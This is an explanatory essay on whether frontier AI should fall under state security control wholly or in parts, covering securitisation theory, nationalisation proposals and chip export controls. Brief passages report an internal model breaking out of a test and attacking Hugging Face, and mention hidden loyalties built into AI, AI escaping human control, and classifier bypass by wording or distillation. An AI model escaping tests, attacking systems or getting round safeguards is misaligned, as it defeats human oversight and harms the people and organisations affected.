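# Is advanced AI a matter of national security as a whole, or only in parts?

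## What does it mean to treat AI as a matter of national security?

National security is the part of government concerned with the survival of the state, meaning its territory, its institutions and its ability to make its own decisions. Governments invoke it to do things they would find hard to justify elsewhere, such as classifying information and punishing people who disclose it, vetting employees, forbidding companies to sell certain goods abroad, and occasionally taking over a company. They now apply some of these measures to artificial intelligence (AI). The United States began restricting China's access to advanced AI chips in 2022, and people have argued ever since about how much further governments should go. Many on both sides agree that AI matters for national security but disagree about how much of AI that covers.

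The dispute mostly concerns frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time. A developer trains one by running software that works through a huge amount of text and other data and adjusts billions of numbers, called the model's weights, until the model predicts that data well. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model, and a copy of the weights fits on a few disks. The computing power for training ("compute") comes from many thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others release the weights, and anyone can then download, run and modify these open-weight models, which the developer cannot take back.

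These models are dual-use, meaning they are useful for both civilian and military or harmful purposes. For example, an engineer can use a model to find and repair software flaws, while an intruder can use it to find and exploit them. AI is also a general-purpose technology, one that, like electricity, spreads through and changes most of the economy. Security controls are the secrecy, licensing, vetting, testing or compulsion that a state justifies by national security. A government can impose them on a missile factory without disturbing many people, but imposing them on something that schools, banks and hospitals use is harder.

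### How an issue becomes a security issue

Security studies once dealt mainly with armies. In *Security*, Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde (1998) argued that security is a type of politics that can arise in any field, including the economy and the environment. An issue becomes a matter of security through a process they called securitisation, in which someone presents it as a threat so grave that it justifies measures outside ordinary politics.

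Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains that, in securitisation theory, calling something a matter of security can make it one, much as saying "I do" at a wedding brings about a marriage. A securitising actor, usually someone with authority such as a minister, declares that a "referent object" (the thing in need of protection, most often the state) faces a threat to its survival. If an audience accepts the declaration, the actor can take exceptional measures that ordinary rules and procedures would not allow. Until then, the declaration is only a "securitising move", which can fail. Terrorism has served to justify mass surveillance and wars, while traffic accidents, which kill more people each year, have not. With AI, companies make such declarations as well as ministers. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) documents large AI companies' use of the language of national security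 in their 2025 advice to the US government.

The audience is the weakest part of this theory. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka point out in *‘Securitization’ revisited* that the 1998 book offers no clear test of when an audience has accepted a threat, or of which audience counts. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Tony Blair failed to win over the British public but got the vote he needed in Parliament. The problem is probably worse for AI, because officials can impose many controls under powers that a legislature granted years earlier for other purposes. A new rule on chip exports, for example, may not need new public assent. Controls might therefore accumulate without any identifiable moment at which "the audience" accepted AI as a threat.

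There is also a way back, which the theory calls desecuritisation: returning an issue to ordinary bargaining and debate. Wæver, in *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), drew the idea from the Cold War, when Eastern European governments treated almost any contact with the West as a danger to the state. Western advocates of détente tried to turn such "threats" into mere "challenges" that ordinary politics could handle. Wæver's slogan was "less security, more politics". But an issue can leave the security agenda for bad reasons as well as good ones. Hansen (2012), in *Reconstructing desecuritisation*, distinguished four routes:

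- The parties stop describing the issue in security terms while the larger conflict continues.
- Another threat takes the issue's place.
- The parties resolve the underlying danger.
- The issue drops out of public discussion altogether, and the people at risk go unheard.

Only the third of these removes the danger. A government that relaxed its AI controls because it had shifted its attention to a different enemy would be taking the second.

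### Whether the threat is real, and whether the remedy fits

A danger can be real without being one the security services should handle. Wæver made this point about the environment. He accepted that the damage might be serious, but worried that calling it a "security" problem would bring in a picture of attack and defence and put the state in charge, when most environmental harm is unintended. Some AI dangers fit that picture well, such as a foreign intelligence service stealing weights, but a faulty model that a hospital relies on fits it badly, though it may kill people too.

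The political theorist Rita Floyd has tried to specify when exceptional measures are justified, drawing on just war theory. In *Symposium introduction*, Floyd argues that a real threat to the survival of something worth protecting is necessary but not sufficient. There must also be a sincere intention to protect it, and the expected good must exceed the expected harm. Exceptional measures must have a better chance of success than less harmful alternatives, including ordinary politics. They should address only the threat that justified them, and must end once it has gone. Floyd's later *When Is Securitization Morally Required?* (2024) distinguishes permission to securitise from a duty to do so. A government has that duty only after it has tried less harmful measures and they have failed, unless it already has good evidence that they cannot work, as when missiles are in the air.

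This is of limited help with AI, because Floyd has in mind measures that most reasonable people would ordinarily find unacceptable, and a testing agreement or a chip licence hardly qualifies. The criminologist Ian Loader, replying in the same symposium, added that security officials commonly deny that they are securitising anything, so they can dispute that the test applies to them. Still, the comparison with milder alternatives also applies to small measures. Showing that a model can help design a pathogen establishes that the threat is real, but not that secrecy, say, would work better than a safety law like those for medicines.

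### The language of threat and the language of risk

In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) studied 25 American "speech acts" to see how far AI has been securitised. These were documents and statements from government bodies, technical organisations and experts, and two news outlets, CNN and *The New York Times*. The researchers tagged passages with thirty codes, such as "threat", "regulation" and "adversary", then counted how often each code appeared and which codes appeared together.

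They sorted the results using a distinction from earlier work on climate policy. Threat language names an enemy and a direct danger, and it justifies secrecy and exceptional action. Risk language describes conditions that could lead to harm, and it justifies precautions such as safety margins. In ordinary politics, people trade one good against another. All three appeared, sometimes within the same government. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, "regulation" made up 20.32% of the codings and "militarization" 1.60%. In a report by the National Security Commission on AI, a body that advised Congress and the president, the figures were 3.34% and 10.67%. Most of the scientific statements focused on protecting humanity rather than the United States. Two texts had no security framing.

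Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells trace threat language to rivalry between great powers and the mandates of defence bodies, and risk language to administrative agencies that already have regulatory tools. They trace the appeal to humanity to scientists who see the danger as global. They expect threat language to help governments bypass normal decision-making, divert money from other priorities and feed an arms race, and risk language to create a vague and permanent sense of insecurity. However, they do not think national motives always work against everyone else. If the US government made companies guard their model weights against China, this would also keep the weights from terrorists. They prefer to manage AI as a risk and, over time, move it into conventional policymaking. They liken a duty to report large training runs to existing requirements on aviation and pharmaceutical companies, but think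 government registration, monitoring and control of every system above some level of capability would probably require securitisation first.

The evidence is thin for conclusions this broad. The researchers chose government documents that explicitly discussed national security, technological risks or emerging threats, so the sample cannot show how common such language is across government. A long commission report also contributes far more coded passages than a one-sentence statement. The researchers considered whether the party in power explains the difference between threat and risk language, and called the result inconclusive. The article describes no check by independent coders, and the texts stop in 2024. Perhaps most important, the study covers attempts to present AI as a security issue but not whether audiences accepted them, so it examines only half of securitisation as the theory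 defines it. The consequences are inferred from theory and earlier cases, and nobody traced a particular text to a particular policy.

The picture depends on which documents one examines. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) maps which words occur close together in official policy texts from 2023 to 2025. In the American texts, the words most closely tied to "safety" were "robustness" and "reliability", and the most influential terms in the network included education, employment and finance. That looks like the regulation of ordinary industries. In the Chinese texts, the word *anquan* covers both safety and security, and the word most closely tied to it was "stability". Two governments can therefore both call AI a security matter and mean rather different things.

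Securitisation may also proceed unevenly within one country. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025), a paper on artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most intellectual work), predicts that warnings will meet resistance where professionals can compare them with their own experience of the technology, but little resistance where the threats are abstract and remote from anyone's daily work. If so, the parts of AI that come under security control may be the least familiar ones, which are not necessarily the most dangerous.

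### Degrees of state control

Even when an audience accepts that something is a threat, the theory doesn't specify what the state then does. *Soft Nationalization* (Convergence Analysis, 2024) lists thirteen sets of policy levers that the US government might use, each ranging from light to heavy, and gives precedents for many of them. The options fall roughly into six degrees.

| Degree | What it would mean for an AI developer | Earlier American case |
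|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | Reporting large training runs, major customers or misuse | Suspicious activity reports in finance |
| Testing | Giving officials early access to models, and admitting inspectors | Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspections |
| Licensing | Needing permission to train, deploy or export | Drug approval; arms export licences |
| Classification | Keeping research secret, with security clearances for staff | Stealth technology |
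| Direction of the firm | Accepting government appointees as directors or executives | Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, 2008 |
| Ownership | Selling most or all of its shares to the state | General Motors, 2009; Conrail, 1976 |

The order is only approximate, because a state with a 10% shareholding may have less influence over a company than a state that can refuse it a licence. This is close to the central claim of the analysis, which distinguishes "total nationalization", where the government takes full ownership and control, from "soft nationalization", where it gains control step by step through whichever levers suit its purpose. Convergence Analysis thought soft nationalization much more likely. Buying out the leading laboratories would be legally and financially difficult, since several belong to some of the world's largest companies, and American policymakers tend to credit private competition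 for their country's lead. More importantly, the government would care about cyberattacks, weapons and keeping technology from China, and it could control those without owning the laboratories.

A commenter using the name Akash objected that these obstacles belong to normal times, and that a government frightened enough of superintelligence would find a way around them. That seems right, and some people do argue for a single state-run project. But the objection bears on whether full ownership will happen, not on whether it would add much to the control a government could already have. Another commenter wondered whether officials might steer a laboratory through informal, unannounced pressure, which would not appear on any list of levers.

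Companies can also restrict themselves before any official asks. Anthropic withheld its model Mythos from general release because of its skill at finding software vulnerabilities, and gave it to selected partners responsible for critical software. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that this concedes the main premise of state control, that some capabilities are too consequential for an ordinary product launch. The concession covers only some capabilities, which matters for whether advanced AI is a security matter as a whole or only in parts.

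### In its entirety, or in parts

How tightly a state controls AI is separate from how much of AI it controls. In the most drastic of three scenarios that Convergence Analysis sketched, the government buys a biotechnology start-up whose AI makes it easy to design lethal viruses, takes over its staff and bans private research into its methods. This control is total, but it covers only a small part of AI, and the rest of the industry carries on. Requiring every frontier developer to report its training runs would be a light form of control that applied very broadly.

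Advanced AI would be a security matter *in its entirety* if a system came under security control simply because it was a frontier model, whatever it could do. The state would claim authority over the weights, chips, research and staff, and over decisions to train and release models. Civilian use might continue on a large scale, but only with the state's permission.

AI would be a security matter *in parts* if the state had to name a particular capability, input or decision and justify controlling it. Everything else would stay under ordinary law, such as product safety, privacy and competition law. The controls on a named part could be as harsh as any in the table.

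Some measures are hard to classify. Compulsory testing of all frontier models fits the second definition if ordinary law governs a model once it passes, and the first if passing only brings a permission that officials can withdraw at will. A rule aimed at one part can also cover the whole. If a developer cannot remove a dangerous ability from a model's weights, restricting access to that ability means restricting access to the weights, and so to everything else the model can do.

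## Why might all of advanced AI belong under state security control?

The strongest case for putting all frontier AI under state control starts from the difficulty of removing dangerous abilities from a model. It has four premises:

1. One general system holds the dangerous and the useful abilities together.
2. The state that leads in building such systems gains a decisive advantage over its rivals.
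3. Private companies cannot keep foreign spies from stealing them.
4. No state tolerates private holders of such force.

The first premise extends the argument to AI as a whole. The second explains why so much is at stake, and the third and fourth are reasons why private companies should not, or will not, stay in charge. These are different claims, since someone could accept the fourth premise as a forecast and still regret the outcome.

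### Who has argued for it

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of the argument in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). He predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. The leading laboratories would more or less "voluntarily" merge, a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power. Aschenbrenner thought that superintelligence (AI much smarter than people) would at first be the most powerful military weapon, and that no chief executive should command it. Civilian uses would come once the danger had passed. The government's relationship with the laboratories might resemble the Pentagon's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and it would not need to own them.

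Aschenbrenner described his main claim as a prediction rather than a recommendation, though he also called the project the only sane option and argued that, if it was coming anyway, it had better come early. Making such a prediction can help bring it about. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats the essay as a case of securitisation that heavily favours national security and gives too little thought to a pause.

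In November 2024 the same idea reached Congress. The first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The original Manhattan Project was the secret wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. All twelve commissioners voted for the report. The proposal was milder than its name suggests, because the government would have paid private companies rather than taken them over. Congress would authorise the executive branch to sign multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the defence secretary would give the project's orders the highest priority with suppliers.

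Talk of a Manhattan Project for AI spread faster than the policy itself. Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?* noted that the Department of Energy had called AI "the next Manhattan Project" in a post. In 2025 the government announced the Genesis Mission, a plan to combine the department's resources with those of technology companies. A commentary in the South China Morning Post objected that the state had owned the original project but would be more like a tenant in this one.

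In May 2026, the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, published *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, in which Mahmood (2026) called new model releases "national security events". His proposals were narrower than that phrase, which sounds like a claim about all of AI. He wanted government testing, tighter export controls, better protection against theft and plans for AI-enabled attacks. He also wanted less regulation of AI infrastructure and faster adoption, and did not ask for public ownership.

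Some support comes from the industry. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", though he thought this unlikely on current trends, according to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*. He was defending OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon, announced hours after the Pentagon moved, at the end of February 2026, to label Anthropic a "supply-chain risk". Anthropic had refused a contract that did not explicitly prohibit mass surveillance of Americans and autonomous weapons.

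Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, made the case more reluctantly in *Locked Down* (August 2026), arguing that modern states have kept their monopoly on violence by absorbing each powerful new technology. There are exceptions, such as the "Crypto Wars", in which the US government failed to stop the spread of strong encryption, but Leicht thought encryption had been unusually hard to control. AI depends on large data centres, scarce chips and nervous investors, all of which give a government leverage. A government with the best AI could also use it to watch for rival developers, track chips and stay ahead, so state control might last. Leicht calls his position "optimistic fatalism" and wants to divide the resulting power between intelligence and civilian agencies, between president and Congress, and between government and outside bodies.

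Aschenbrenner expected a frightening demonstration, such as an AI system autonomously hacking critical systems, to jolt Washington into starting a state project. Something close to that has happened, but by December 2026 there was still no such project. Mythos had caused alarm, and Leicht reports that an internal OpenAI model broke out of a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The government mostly responded by negotiating. In September six AI and chip companies signed a voluntary commitment at the White House. Anthropic was meanwhile preparing to sell shares to the public, which Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* complained about. Aschenbrenner's dates have not yet passed, so his forecast may still come true.

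### One model, two uses

Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, accepts the first premise but draws the opposite conclusion. In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, he wrote that models like Mythos are both weapons and the next big software product. Much of a country's gain from AI comes from making its firms more productive, so winning the race requires the technology to spread quickly through the economy. A government that kept the models to itself because they are weapons would lose much of that gain.

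Aschenbrenner argued that civilian uses could wait, just as nuclear power followed the bomb and Boeing built bombers before the 707. But the 707 was a separate aircraft, so the air force could keep its bombers while airlines bought jets. If the same model weights are both the weapon and the product, releasing the product also releases the weapon. Companies also sold frontier models to the public first, so a state project would now have to take away something people already use.

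How far a company can sell a model's useful abilities without its dangerous ones depends on who has the weights. To release its model Fable 5, Anthropic had to show officials that its classifiers, which detect dangerous requests so that the system can refuse them, worked well enough. Officials eventually agreed that they did. The dangerous and useful abilities were still in the same weights, but Anthropic could sell mostly the useful ones because customers never received the weights. This does not work for an open-weight model, because anyone can train the safeguards out.

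Leicht doubts that officials will stay satisfied even if companies keep their models on their own servers. Someone may find wording that gets past the classifier, or copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers (distillation). Companies can only reply that this is unlikely or would take time, which will not reassure an intelligence official. This is a fair point about how officials behave, but states license many things that carry some remaining risk, and a small chance of misuse is a reason for control in proportion to the possible damage. That might mean very strict control for a model that could help start a pandemic, but not for most models.

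### How much does a lead matter?

Aschenbrenner thought that a lead of months could decide a war because he expected automated AI research, in which AI systems design and improve their successors, to compress a decade of progress into a year. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes a possible outcome in which the first project to build AGI at some point determines what happens next for the world, and shares power only if it chooses to. How likely this is depends on how fast, large and concentrated the burst of progress is.

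Against this, AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* points out that a state either has nuclear weapons or doesn't, and that even an old, crude weapon changes the state's position in the world. AI's strategic value is a matter of degree. Followers have also stayed close behind the leaders. Mahmood estimates that open-weight models catch up with the frontier in three months on average. A lead that short is decisive only if the leader can use it to do something irreversible.

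The three-month figure may be a poor guide to a world where AI is locked down, though, because followers catch up partly by distilling models that leading companies sell access to. A state that ended this access, and used its own AI to hold others back, might open a much larger gap. So the second premise is true under certain conditions, mainly very fast automated AI research, and nobody knows whether those conditions will arise. Mahmood, who takes the risks seriously, says AI might be able to speed up weapons research with little human involvement in one year or in ten.

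If a lead of a few months in AI would be decisive, the state needs whichever arrangement produces the best models soonest. That may be private competition, so a decisive advantage would not by itself show that the state should build the models.

### Keeping spies out

Aschenbrenner thought security alone made a government project necessary. In 2024 he forecast that key AGI breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months, as quoted in Axios's *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). That period has now passed, and none of these arguments includes public proof of such a leak, but people with quite different politics share the worry. Mahmood states that no major AI company could prevent a sophisticated state from stealing its frontier models, and that adversaries could probably sabotage them too. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* (December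 2026), Wiblin considers it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing model weights.

States can leak secrets too. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, the philosopher Toby Ord recalls that Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project. He concludes that even with the security of Los Alamos, the project's main laboratory, AI developers would lose their key ideas and rivals would stay close behind. This applies more to ideas, which people carry in their heads, than to weights, which are a large file on guarded machines. A government might do much better at protecting the weights. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), based on a year's work and more than a hundred interviews with specialists including former state hackers, warns that a national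 project would be hard to set up and secure.

As a less drastic remedy, Wiblin suggests that Congress could require companies to fix their security before they train more powerful models, and expects support from both parties. Companies would need help from intelligence agencies, and some would resent the inspections, but they would still run their own research.

Full secrecy might also undermine the American lead it is meant to protect. Ball notes that foreign nationals make up as much as half of the research staff at frontier laboratories, and doubts that a "Manhattan Project" could employ them. Aschenbrenner expected extreme vetting, constant monitoring and reduced freedom to leave. Many researchers could work elsewhere instead.

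In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, a blogger and former frontier-lab engineer, describes a thought experiment in which the government forces an unwilling company to retrain a model that refuses military tasks. The retraining takes twice as long as usual, and a few senior researchers resign. Investors start to price in political risk, the company struggles to pay for its computing, and the government rescues it in exchange for board seats and more classified work. Security clearances then divide the staff, and the government ends up controlling a company that is no longer at the frontier.

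The story is invented, and it assumes that rival companies are free to hire the people who leave. Merging all the leading laboratories would remove most of those rivals, at least inside the country. But the story does show an important way in which seizing a laboratory differs from seizing a steel mill, because much of a laboratory's value is knowledge that its staff have never written down, and a government cannot requisition that.

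### Private power and the state

The fourth premise is partly historical and partly ethical. Leicht supplies most of the history. On the ethics, Aschenbrenner argues that democracies put elected governments in charge of armies, and that courts, constitutions and the habit of refusing illegal orders have restrained those governments for centuries, while AI companies have no comparable restraints. He worried that a chief executive with superintelligence could overthrow the government.

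Altman agrees up to a point. He believes in deferring to elected officials but apparently wants to keep a veto. In the same exchange he said he was "terrified" of a world in which AI companies act as though they had more power than the government, but also of a government that approved of mass domestic surveillance. Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026) reported that he pledged OpenAI would not take part in such surveillance even if it became legal.

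In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer argues that every major technological revolution, especially in information and communications, brings calls for central control in the name of safety, security or jobs. He rejects outright government ownership, government shareholdings and profit-sharing because he thinks they all replace the market experiments that show what works with political decisions. He would deal with the risks through broad taxes and generally applicable rules.

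A long record of such calls doesn't show that all of them were wrong. States did keep nuclear weapons for themselves, and few people regret it. Leicht also replies that the printing press spread because no government of the time was strong enough to stop it, and that today's governments are far stronger. So the disagreement is about whether AI is more like the printing press or nuclear weapons, which is close to the question the argument was supposed to settle.

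The US government's recent conduct fits a weaker version of the premise. In its dispute with Anthropic, it wanted to set the terms on which it used the company's models. Futurism quoted the head of the defence contractor Palantir warning that technology companies that defied the military would bring nationalisation on themselves. Thierer notes that by June 2026 officials had held preliminary talks about taking shares in AI companies. The government seems to want leverage over these companies, but it let Anthropic sell Fable 5 to the public, so it evidently tolerates private holders of frontier models within limits that it would like to set.

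### What the comparison with the bomb gets right

All four premises draw partly on a comparison with nuclear weapons. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, observes that people have compared AI to at least fifty other things, from electricity to contact with extraterrestrials, but that the nuclear comparison has prevailed. Gibbons finds it useful as a warning against giving one person enormous responsibility. In the United States the president alone can order a nuclear launch, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that might eventually contribute to harming millions. This parallel offers only limited support for state control, however, because the state took charge of the bomb and then gave one person the authority to use it, an arrangement that makes most Americans uncomfortable.

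AI differs from nuclear weapons in how it causes harm. Nobody sells nuclear weapons to the public, whereas a released AI model does its damage later, through the people who misuse it. Other differences appear in the works that Hatz reviewed. The bomb is one narrow kind of weapon, while AI is a general-purpose technology that is digital, hard to detect and developed by private companies, and experts disagree about its dangers. Hatz still thinks the comparison is worth making, because it is also useful to learn which nuclear policies would fail for AI. The comparison seems to work best for chips, which are physical and scarce. Several proposals in the review treat them as the counterpart of uranium and plutonium.

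*Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa* (Poneman, 2024) notes that the people, intellectual property and money behind AI are mostly in the private sector, and concludes that governments have missed the chance to monopolise its development. For a state project, this is the most important difference from 1942, when the US government could build an industry that did not yet exist. It would now have to take over the existing AI industry or pay for a second one. Ball doubts that Americans who already dislike privately funded data centres would want to spend hundreds of billions of tax dollars on public ones.

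### One project or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a self-described rough research note, examines the likely effects of a government merging the leading Western laboratories.

A single state-run project would have no Western competitors to beat, so it could spend more time on safety. The benefit may be modest, because regulation could also slow a race between companies, and companies sometimes compete to look safer than each other. The project could ease or intensify the race with China. Pooling all Western computing power might lengthen the American lead and leave time to slow down at the critical moment. But China might respond by centralising its own effort, and pausing a project founded to beat China would be politically hard.

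Combining the AI companies' work in a single project would help security by leaving fewer systems to defend and giving better access to government protection. But the project would also be a more tempting target, and could provoke earlier and more serious attacks. If it grew large enough, it might have as many people and buildings to protect as the separate companies had. Forethought expects centralisation to do more to protect model weights from less capable thieves than from China, which has the skill to steal them and would have an even stronger motive to try.

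The analysis makes its most confident claims about power. A merged project would control more resources than any single company, and no competitor would have both the expertise and the incentive to expose its misconduct. It would also have less reason to sell its best models and be closer to the government. A small group could more easily build hidden loyalties into the AI system and use it to seize control. Designers could add safeguards, such as letting many companies adapt and sell the project's models, but a powerful project could later abandon these policies.

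Forethought's best guess is that centralisation would be bad on balance, mainly because of this last effect, though it stresses that nobody should be confident either way. The guess rests on the contestable judgements that the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI is below 10% and that the government could secure several projects at once. Someone who thought that AI was much more likely to escape human control, and that only a merger would stop the projects racing each other, could reasonably favour centralisation.

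The note also disputes the claim that a single project is inevitable. Rising training costs favour fewer developers, but not necessarily just one, because two developers could split the revenue and both make money if AGI brings in more than twice what it costs to train. Governments can also become deeply involved through defence contracts and partnerships without merging the developers. Aschenbrenner could therefore be right that the government will step in but wrong about a merger.

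### Public ownership for other reasons

Some people want to nationalise AI companies without accepting any of this. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) proposes that the government turn the two companies into public agencies if they fail financially. (The co-author is Nathan Sanders. Senator Bernie Sanders has separately proposed that the government own half of the large AI companies.) National laboratories would develop the models, and local or regional utilities would run the computing, much as they supply water. The models would be open, answerable to the public, free of advertising, and trained only on properly licensed data.

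This argument is about who should benefit from AI and who should direct it. It mentions foreign enemies only as a source of cheap competing models, and Schneier and Sanders regard the race to AGI as a story for investors. Their remedy also conflicts with a security lockdown, because they want public ownership in order to open the models up. Aschenbrenner wanted the state involved in order to close them. If a government bought the laboratories on democratic grounds and then classified their work, it would defeat the openness that public ownership was meant to achieve.

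The two arguments sometimes merge. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, calls for expropriating AI companies under a subheading that describes their product as "a weapon of mass destruction". But Ackerman also complains that these companies are embedding themselves in the security state, so handing the laboratories to the intelligence agencies would do little to satisfy him.

### How much of the argument survives

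The third premise holds up best, at least as a description of companies today. It justifies having the government provide or require a level of security that companies cannot reach alone. The first premise holds for model weights, but much less for access to a model that stays on its developer's servers. Together, the two premises make a strong case for treating the weights of the most dangerous models as if they were state secrets, but a much weaker case for controlling everything people do with those models.

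The fourth premise is sound only as a prediction that governments will demand a say, which they already do. It doesn't show how much say they should have, and the worry about unaccountable power applies to a merged state project as well as to a company.

The argument therefore depends heavily on the second premise. If AI research begins to automate itself so fast that a few months' lead becomes permanent, a government would have little time to identify dangerous capabilities one by one, and controlling the whole frontier for a while might be the only option that works. The case for full control may become sound if this happens, and it would be sensible to plan for that, but a government that acted on it now would accept secrecy and lose talent for an advantage that may never arrive.

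## How can security-relevant parts be told from the rest?

Importance alone is a poor guide for a government deciding which parts of advanced AI to control. A country cannot survive long without food, yet most governments leave food largely to farmers and shops.

In *The Logic of Strategic Assets* (2020), the political scientists Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe tried to work out which resources and technologies deserve attention from the highest levels of the state. They were partly reacting to people who call something "strategic" in order to advance an agenda. In their account, an asset is strategic in proportion to

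importance × externality × nationalization.

Importance is the asset's military or economic usefulness. An externality is an effect that the people deciding about the asset don't take into account, such as the benefit other firms get from one company's research. "Nationalization" here means the degree to which these effects stay with one nation and its allies instead of reaching everybody, not state ownership.

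Nobody can measure these factors on a common scale, so the formula isn't meant for calculation. But because the factors are multiplied, one close to zero brings the whole product close to zero, however large the others are. So machine guns and even nuclear weapons can score low. For example, if an army already wants machine guns and several firms will sell them, a minister has no neglect to correct.

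Ding and Dafoe derive three kinds of strategic logic from the formula:

- Cumulative: an early lead builds on itself and shuts out latecomers. Aircraft engines fit this pattern, because a new manufacturer needs huge investment and years of experience before it can compete.
- Infrastructure: the asset improves so much of the economy or the armed forces that no investor can collect more than a fraction of the gains, so firms invest too little. Electricity is the obvious case.
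- Dependency: a country relies on a few foreign suppliers who could cut it off, as oil importers discovered in the 1970s.

They class AI mainly as infrastructure. If they are right, helping AI spread may be sensible even if it is highly strategic. They also warn that identifying an asset as strategic does not by itself justify any particular policy. They think that during the rivalry with Japan in the 1980s, American officials misjudged which technologies were strategic.

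The formula is about competition between states, so it can miss threats that all countries share. A model that helped terrorists start a pandemic would score low on nationalization because it would endanger every country, but a government should still care about it. Deciding what to restrict requires asking about harm as well as advantage.

### The small yard and the high fence

In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on Renewing American Economic Leadership*, Sullivan (2023), President Biden's national security adviser, promised to limit US export controls to technology that "could tilt the military balance" and to leave most trade with China alone. He called this rule "a small yard and high fence", meaning that the government would restrict few technologies, but strictly.

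The usual objection to a "small yard" of restricted technologies is that it keeps growing. According to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, American export control rules grew by the better part of a thousand pages in 30 months. Triolo, in *Rethinking the "Small Yard, High Fence" Framework*, complains that officials called chips, chipmaking equipment, AI, quantum computing, biotechnology and green technology matters of national security, which pulled in entire supply chains. Officials also kept changing what counted as "advanced". In October 2022 the government restricted the best chips for training AI. Nvidia designed a weaker chip that complied, so a year later the government lowered the threshold. Nvidia adapted again with the H20, which proved very good at running finished models, and in April 2025 the government required licences for that too. The same month, China began to require licences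 for exports of seven rare earth elements and magnets, which American missile makers need.

Triolo works for a consultancy that advises on business with China. The Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working* takes the opposite view, arguing that the controls cover the right technologies but are poorly enforced. Smugglers can get around paper declarations by relabelling boxes in a rented warehouse, and checking where chips end up would stop them without restricting anything new. The essay also points out that the Trump administration has since loosened the controls, allowing H20 and H200 sales in return for a share of Nvidia's revenue. The range of controlled technologies can therefore shrink, although in this case commercial bargaining seems to have mattered at least as much as any finding that the chips had become harmless.

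The two sides are partly describing different things. Lowering the threshold after Nvidia had designed a chip to fall just below it closed a loophole in an existing control, while adding biotechnology and green technology extended controls to new fields. Geoffrey Gertz, in The New York Times' *Goodbye to Small Yard, High Fence* (2024), traces the trouble to the strategy itself, which tried to keep as large a lead as possible over China without upsetting the world economy. Because almost any technology contributes something to a lead, that goal sets no clear limit on what to restrict. Sullivan's military test sounds much narrower, but it sets a limit only if officials have to show how a particular item would tilt the military balance and how long the restriction would prevent that.

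### Spreading a technology or withholding it

A more basic objection, which Ball made to a state monopoly, is that a country gains from AI largely by spreading it. Economic history offers some support. Ding told Wang (2025), in *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology*, that the leading countries in past industrial revolutions were those that spread general-purpose technologies across their whole economies, not necessarily those that monopolised the newest inventions. On the podcast ChinaTalk, Ding gave the example of Britain, which he said overtook the Netherlands and France less through its cotton mills than through the slow spread of iron machinery through the rest of its economy.

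In the Senate testimony *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, Ding (2023) tried to measure the difference between inventing technology and spreading it. China's average world ranking on measures of innovation, such as its best universities and the research budgets of its top firms, was 13.8, close to the American 11.9. On measures of diffusion, such as links between universities and business, China averaged 47.2 and the United States 26.9. Averages of rankings are crude, and these date from 2020. Ding also put Chinese language models years behind, which is no longer true. But the distinction doesn't depend on these figures, and it implies that a control that slows adoption at home reduces national power as well as profits. Ding noted that the argument has less bearing on military power or control of supply chains, so it cannot show that a dangerous ability should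 circulate freely.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor contrast "nonproliferation", or limits on who can get powerful AI, with resilience, a society's capacity to deal with harm. They think nonproliferation relies too much on one barrier. The knowledge needed to build capable models is widespread and training keeps getting cheaper, so governments would have to keep tightening the limits. If someone leaked a model's weights anyway, a society that had neglected its other defences would be vulnerable. Defences further downstream work wherever the attacker got help. A terrorist with good instructions for making a pathogen still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and governments can screen orders of synthetic DNA.

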